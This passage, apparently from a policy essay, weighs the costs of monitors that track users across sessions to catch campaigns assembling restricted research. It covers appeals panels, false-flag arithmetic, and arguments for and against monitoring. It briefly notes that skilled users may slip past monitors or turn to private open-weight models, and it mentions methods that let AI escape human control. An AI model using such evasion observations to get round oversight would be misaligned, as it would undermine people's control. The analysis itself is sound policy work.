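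Appeals can correct some mistakes. To make a good case, a researcher needs to know what the monitor found, but telling someone "you have A to D, and we refused E" reveals the complete list. A laboratory could let a small panel of cleared experts see the list, question the researcher about the work and decide within a fixed time. If the appeal succeeds, the panel should also correct the inventory or approve the project, or the monitor will raise the same flag in the next session.

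Under OpenAI's planned system, customers can share content to support an appeal, so a company with secret research might have to reveal it to prove its innocence. A customer that kept no records may have nothing to show. Large companies can assign lawyers and security staff to these problems more easily than an independent scientist can.

If each of the 735 false flags left after the second review stops a researcher for two working days, the total loss is 1,470 working days, or nearly seven working years. That is about 25 days of legitimate work lost for each campaign caught.

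### When the costs may be justified

Twenty-five days is little to give up to prevent a catastrophe, but catching a campaign doesn't always prevent one. Some users would have given up or failed to combine the pieces anyway, and others would get the missing piece elsewhere. If only one in 100 of the campaigns caught would otherwise have produced the restricted result, preventing each result would take about 2,500 days, or 11 working years. A society might readily accept that to stop a method that lets AI systems escape human control, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for a method that only makes training slightly cheaper.

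Supporters of monitoring can add that the alternatives also burden honest people. A rule that blocks every component would take A to E away from everyone, and Glukhov and colleagues proved that strict limits on single answers withhold useful knowledge. A monitor with memory can spare most users these losses. If the list contains only a few severe results, monitoring will affect few fields, and experts can review each flag carefully.

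Opponents can reply that nobody knows the important numbers. The catch rate comes from simulated cyberattacks, and a monitor may catch careless users while missing the skilled ones who pose the greatest danger. Those users could also run an open-weight model privately. If there is only one real campaign in a million conversations, the provider would raise 14,700 false flags for a 66% chance of catching it. Keeping the record also creates a new risk of theft, even if no campaign takes place.

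They can also doubt that the list would stay short. Once a company has built the system, adding another subject takes it little effort, while researchers in that subject bear most of the burden. It could be tempted to add methods that threaten its business as well as methods that threaten the public. An independent body could require evidence for each addition and remove entries that are no longer dangerous or secret, but its members would need access to the list and enough expertise to judge it.

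The case for monitoring is stronger inside an AI laboratory than across a provider's customers. The laboratory already keeps many of the necessary records, its staff know that their work is subject to review, and an appeals panel can examine the research directly. A provider must watch far more people to find each campaign and has less evidence with which to clear the innocent. It would be reasonable to begin with a laboratory's own agents and a very short list of subjects, then measure false alarms and delays before adding subjects or extending the monitoring to people.
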